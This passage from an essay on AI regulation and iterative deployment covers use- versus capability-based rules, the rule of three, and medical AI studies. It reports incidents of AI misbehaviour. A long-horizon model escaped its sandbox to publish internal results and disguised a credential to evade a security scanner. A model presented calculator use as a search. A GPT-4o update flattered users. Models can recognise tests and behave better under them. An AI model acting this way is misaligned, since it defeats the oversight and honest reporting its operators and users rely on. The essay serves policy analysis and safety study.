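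An order also becomes harder to apply as other models build on the first. A version the same company trained further is fairly easy to identify. A student model trained only on the first model's answers was not trained directly on the improperly collected data, so a court would have to decide whether its developer had used that data "in part". If another firm made the student, the order may not bind that firm. As in Ever's case, an order also cannot take back the advantages the original model has already brought the company.

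Destroying a general-purpose model may also be out of proportion to the violation. A diet app's owner loses relatively little when its model is destroyed. But if a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and only a small fraction of its data was unlawful, destroying it would lose that investment and disrupt every product built on it. Regulators might prefer to have the developer remove only what the model learned from that data, but they would have good reason to doubt that the removal was permanent, because retraining quickly undid the added safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

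### Should the law follow use or capability?

American proposals for regulating the most advanced models are mostly based on what a model can do, or on a rough proxy for it. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest of these developers must publish their safety plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called for federal law to go further, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

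The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, even if the developer intended only harmless uses. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in the title of a November 2026 article that the bill would "criminalize today's AI".

The argument for regulating use is that harm depends heavily on the setting. A recruiter and an applicant can use the same CV software with very different consequences. A rule written for recruitment can require the right tests, such as checking whether the software disadvantages women, without restricting games or holiday planners. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example supports this approach.

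However, a rule about use helps little against criminals, who hide their purpose, or armed forces, which may be exempt. A rule about capability can take effect before anyone has chosen a use. This is especially important if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it can't withdraw the model afterward. Such a rule also puts the duty on the company that knows most about the model, instead of on a business using it, such as a hotel chain, that knows very little about it.

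The computation used to train a model is easy to count but only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. The drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules used very little compared with the legal threshold, and distillation can produce a highly capable model that also falls below it. Tests of a model's skills are more relevant, but they can miss what it might do with better tools or further training.

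Capability rules would not protect a job applicant from a weak but biased screening tool, and use rules would not stop a general model's security capabilities from spreading. The EU therefore has both, and it combined them in a ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban applies to systems intended for that purpose, and to general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider can no longer defend such a tool simply by saying that it was meant for something else.

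This works because the forbidden image is fairly easy to recognise. A similar rule for computer security would be harder to write, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same code.

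## Does starting with low-stakes use make later high-stakes use safer?

Some developers defend early release as a safety measure. OpenAI has made this case for iterative deployment more fully than any other company.

### The case for starting small

OpenAI made the case for this approach in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), after offering GPT-3 to outside developers for almost two years. It said the experience had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Its method was to start with a few users, study new uses in pilots, and apply the lessons before a larger launch.

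People use a product in ways its testers never think of, so real use exposes faults that tests miss. While the stakes are low, those faults do little harm, and the developer can correct them before the losses add up, as in Christiano's definition. Hospitals, schools and lawmakers also get to know a weak system before they have to deal with a strong one. OpenAI argues in *Our principles* that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", and that this takes time.

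The argument depends on capabilities growing in steps. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with a world in which AI suddenly jumps from toy problems to transforming society. Developers in that world would learn little from today's systems about the transformative one, so the best way to prepare would be to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it took that approach in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, which would let developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

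Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the release of GPT-2 was already iterative. OpenAI published smaller versions first and the full model nine months later. If Brundage is right, iterative deployment can include long waits between steps and is not in itself a reason to release quickly.

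### Faults that came to light in use

Before GPT-3's release, OpenAI worried most about political disinformation. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, many of them in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a pilot showed that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts were more dangerous. It built software to detect prohibited content and later used it to clean the training data for new models, so what it learned from one model's users helped make later models safer.

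OpenAI now also uses old conversations to test new models, as *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains. Engineers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove the last answer, have the new model write its own, and search the results for bad behaviour. The company tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations. The method would have caught "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 was released. In calculator hacking, the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

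In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared these forecasts with those from an older test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. When a fault's rate changed by at least half after a release, the forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the older test. OpenAI can run the replay test at full strength only because so many people chat with its models.

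The most serious recent example involved OpenAI's staff rather than consumers. In 2026 the company gave some of them access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model got out of its sandbox to publish results it had been told to post only internally. In another case it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. Existing tests had not predicted either incident. OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations, found that the new safeguards missed only low-severity cases, and restored limited access.

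This is good evidence for small, closely monitored releases, but weaker evidence for mass-market ones. OpenAI could pause the model because only its own staff were using it. The company had already released a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT's users when it discovered that the update flattered people.

Everyday use also mainly reveals faults that users notice. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, and then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This can find problems nobody thought to test for, but it would miss failures like those in Kongsilp's simulation, where customers thanked the agent even though it had failed.

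### What a million harmless chats can prove

Suppose a chatbot has had a million conversations without a serious failure. If each conversation independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

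For a million conversations, the limit is three per million. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported series of operations with no complications.

A limit of three failures per million conversations is reassuring for a recipe app, but it applies only to conversations like those already observed, and only if someone would have noticed a failure. The table uses invented numbers to show how the limit changes when one assumption at a time fails.

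| What is different | Calculation | Highest rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 ÷ 1,000,000 | 3 per million chats |
| Users notice only one serious failure in ten | 3 ÷ 100,000 | 30 per million chats |
| The chats came from 10,000 people, and each person's chats succeed or fail together | 3 ÷ 10,000 | 300 per million chats |
| An agent takes 1,000 steps per task, each as risky as one chat | 1 − (1 − 0.000003)¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 3,000 per million tasks |
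| The new product answers only questions about infants' medicine doses, which came up in 100 of the chats | 3 ÷ 100 | 30,000 per million chats |

The last row matters most for a move into medicine. If a subject came up in only a hundred of a million chats, those chats provide very little evidence about it, yet all of a clinic's questions may be about that subject. The row for agents is probably optimistic, because a step that sends a payment or submits a form is riskier than a reply in a chat. To show that no more than three tasks in a million fail, a developer would need a million tasks, or a billion such steps, without a failure.

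Steps and queries also differ in how likely they are to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a few unusual queries often carry most of the risk, and that a small trial may not include any of them. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 attempts at misuse, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A developer can therefore learn something about failures it hasn't yet seen, though the method assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones.

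A low failure rate in low-stakes use may not carry over to high-stakes use, where people can have more to gain from making the system fail. Few people gain much from fooling a recipe bot, but a thief who finds a message that fools a bank's AI agent will send it repeatedly. The average failure rate among honest customers then matters less than whether a thief can find such a message.

The model may also behave differently in a different setting. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, but it also labelled nearly all the examples from traditional tests that way. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which is a reason to learn from everyday use. But a model might also be able to distinguish a chat about recipes from control of a payment system, and good behaviour in the chat would then be weak evidence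 of how it would handle payments.

OpenAI's replay method has similar limits. The company doesn't expect it to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The main experiments also left out business customers, the API and the coding tool Codex, where much high-stakes work is done. Even between two versions of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 but later observed 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

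### The same model in a living room and in a clinic

Two medical studies that used GPT-4o reached very different results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of invented patients, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

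When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

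Much of the loss happened during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

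Tests with exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures. This supports testing with real people, as advocates of iterative deployment recommend. But GPT-4o was already a mass-market model, and whatever OpenAI had learned from everyday chats had not removed the weakness. Newer models may do better, though Bean and colleagues warn that higher exam scores may not mean better results for users.

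The other study took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 patient visits (the two groups compared add up to 39,579). Penda gave about half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which checks the patient's record in the background as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, yellow is advice the clinician can ignore, and red is a warning they have to acknowledge before continuing.

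Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. OpenAI funded the study, chose the doctors and helped write the paper. The doctors judged only the written records, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

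Penda didn't retrain GPT-4o. It adapted the product around the model, and several differences could explain why people did better with it:

| | Public in the UK study | Clinicians at Penda |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | People without medical expertise | Clinicians with three years of training and a supervised internship |
| What the model sees | Whatever the person thinks to mention | The patient's record, including vital signs and test results |
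| When it answers | When the person asks | Automatically, at set points in the visit |
| Its instructions | Those of a general assistant | Kenyan guidelines and examples of each type of warning |
| Who checks the answer | The person who asked | A clinician who can examine the patient |

The studies also measured different things, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Training the staff mattered. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could have been chance. The drop reached 12.7% after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left serious warnings unresolved.

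Penda had also started small, but inside the clinic. In 2024 it offered an earlier version that clinicians consulted by pressing a button, and it reviewed 100 of the answers without finding a harmful one. By the rule of three, this only rules out a rate of harmful answers above about 3%. Later, live use showed that the new version slowed down when many clinicians worked at once, so its warnings came too late. Questions about recipes or homework, even in large numbers, would not have revealed that problem. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

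A randomised trial of the same tool, with 9,691 patients at Penda, found no clear benefit to patients' health (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could also be due to chance. The recorded diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool. Michigan Public (2026) quotes co-author Bilal Mateen as saying that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care", and reports that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful benefit.

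Reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool among the 4,693 patients analysed in its group. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 6.4 per 10,000 visits. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the upper limit across the chain is roughly 250 cases a year. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their trial was too small to detect rare harms. If a trial with thousands of patients leaves this much uncertainty, a clean record in everyday chat can't show whether a medical tool is safe.

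### Does early release speed up the race?

Early release may also leave less time to learn from it, because a popular product brings in money, as ChatGPT did for OpenAI, and pushes competitors to follow.

The releases of late 2022 are the standard example. In November Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. Google, which had been cautious about giving the public a chatbot, announced Bard in February 2023, and Microsoft unveiled a chatbot in its search engine Bing the next day. During long conversations, Bing's chatbot became hostile and declared its love for a journalist. Within ten days of the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. This quick response supports the case for learning from use, but the rushed launches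 support the objection.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress. It released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The delay of about a year did not stop the public from getting a similar product from OpenAI.

Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters about the risk that the launch would accelerate AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the launch less would reduce the acceleration. Competition can also weaken safeguards directly. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

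Defenders of early release reply that withholding a model doesn't stop progress inside laboratories, so the public would encounter the technology later, when it is more powerful, and with less experience of it. Schools, for example, began to rethink homework in 2023 because students were using ChatGPT, not because researchers had warned them about language models.

Whether early release makes later use safer depends on how much it speeds up the next model. Suppose a company can release a model now or in two years, and that a much more dangerous model would arrive in six years if it waits. Waiting leaves four years to learn from the first model. Releasing now leaves five years if it brings the dangerous model forward by one year, but only three if it brings it forward by three. Early release gives society more time to prepare only if it brings the learning forward by more than it brings the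 danger forward, and nobody has measured how much it brings the danger forward.

### Pacing the steps

By 2026 the dispute had moved from whether to release models to how fast companies should build them. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a November essay, Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

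OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. In late November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* accepts that superintelligence might arrive too fast for society to adapt in the "normal way".

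These proposals keep the idea of learning step by step but no longer rely on competing companies to leave enough time between steps. The time needed depends on the setting. A developer can rerun its tests and repair a monitor within 90 days. At Penda, just enrolling patients for the randomised trial took 85 days, and the results appeared in June 2026, eleven months after enrolment ended. By then GPT-4o was several generations old, and hospitals were already choosing among its successors.
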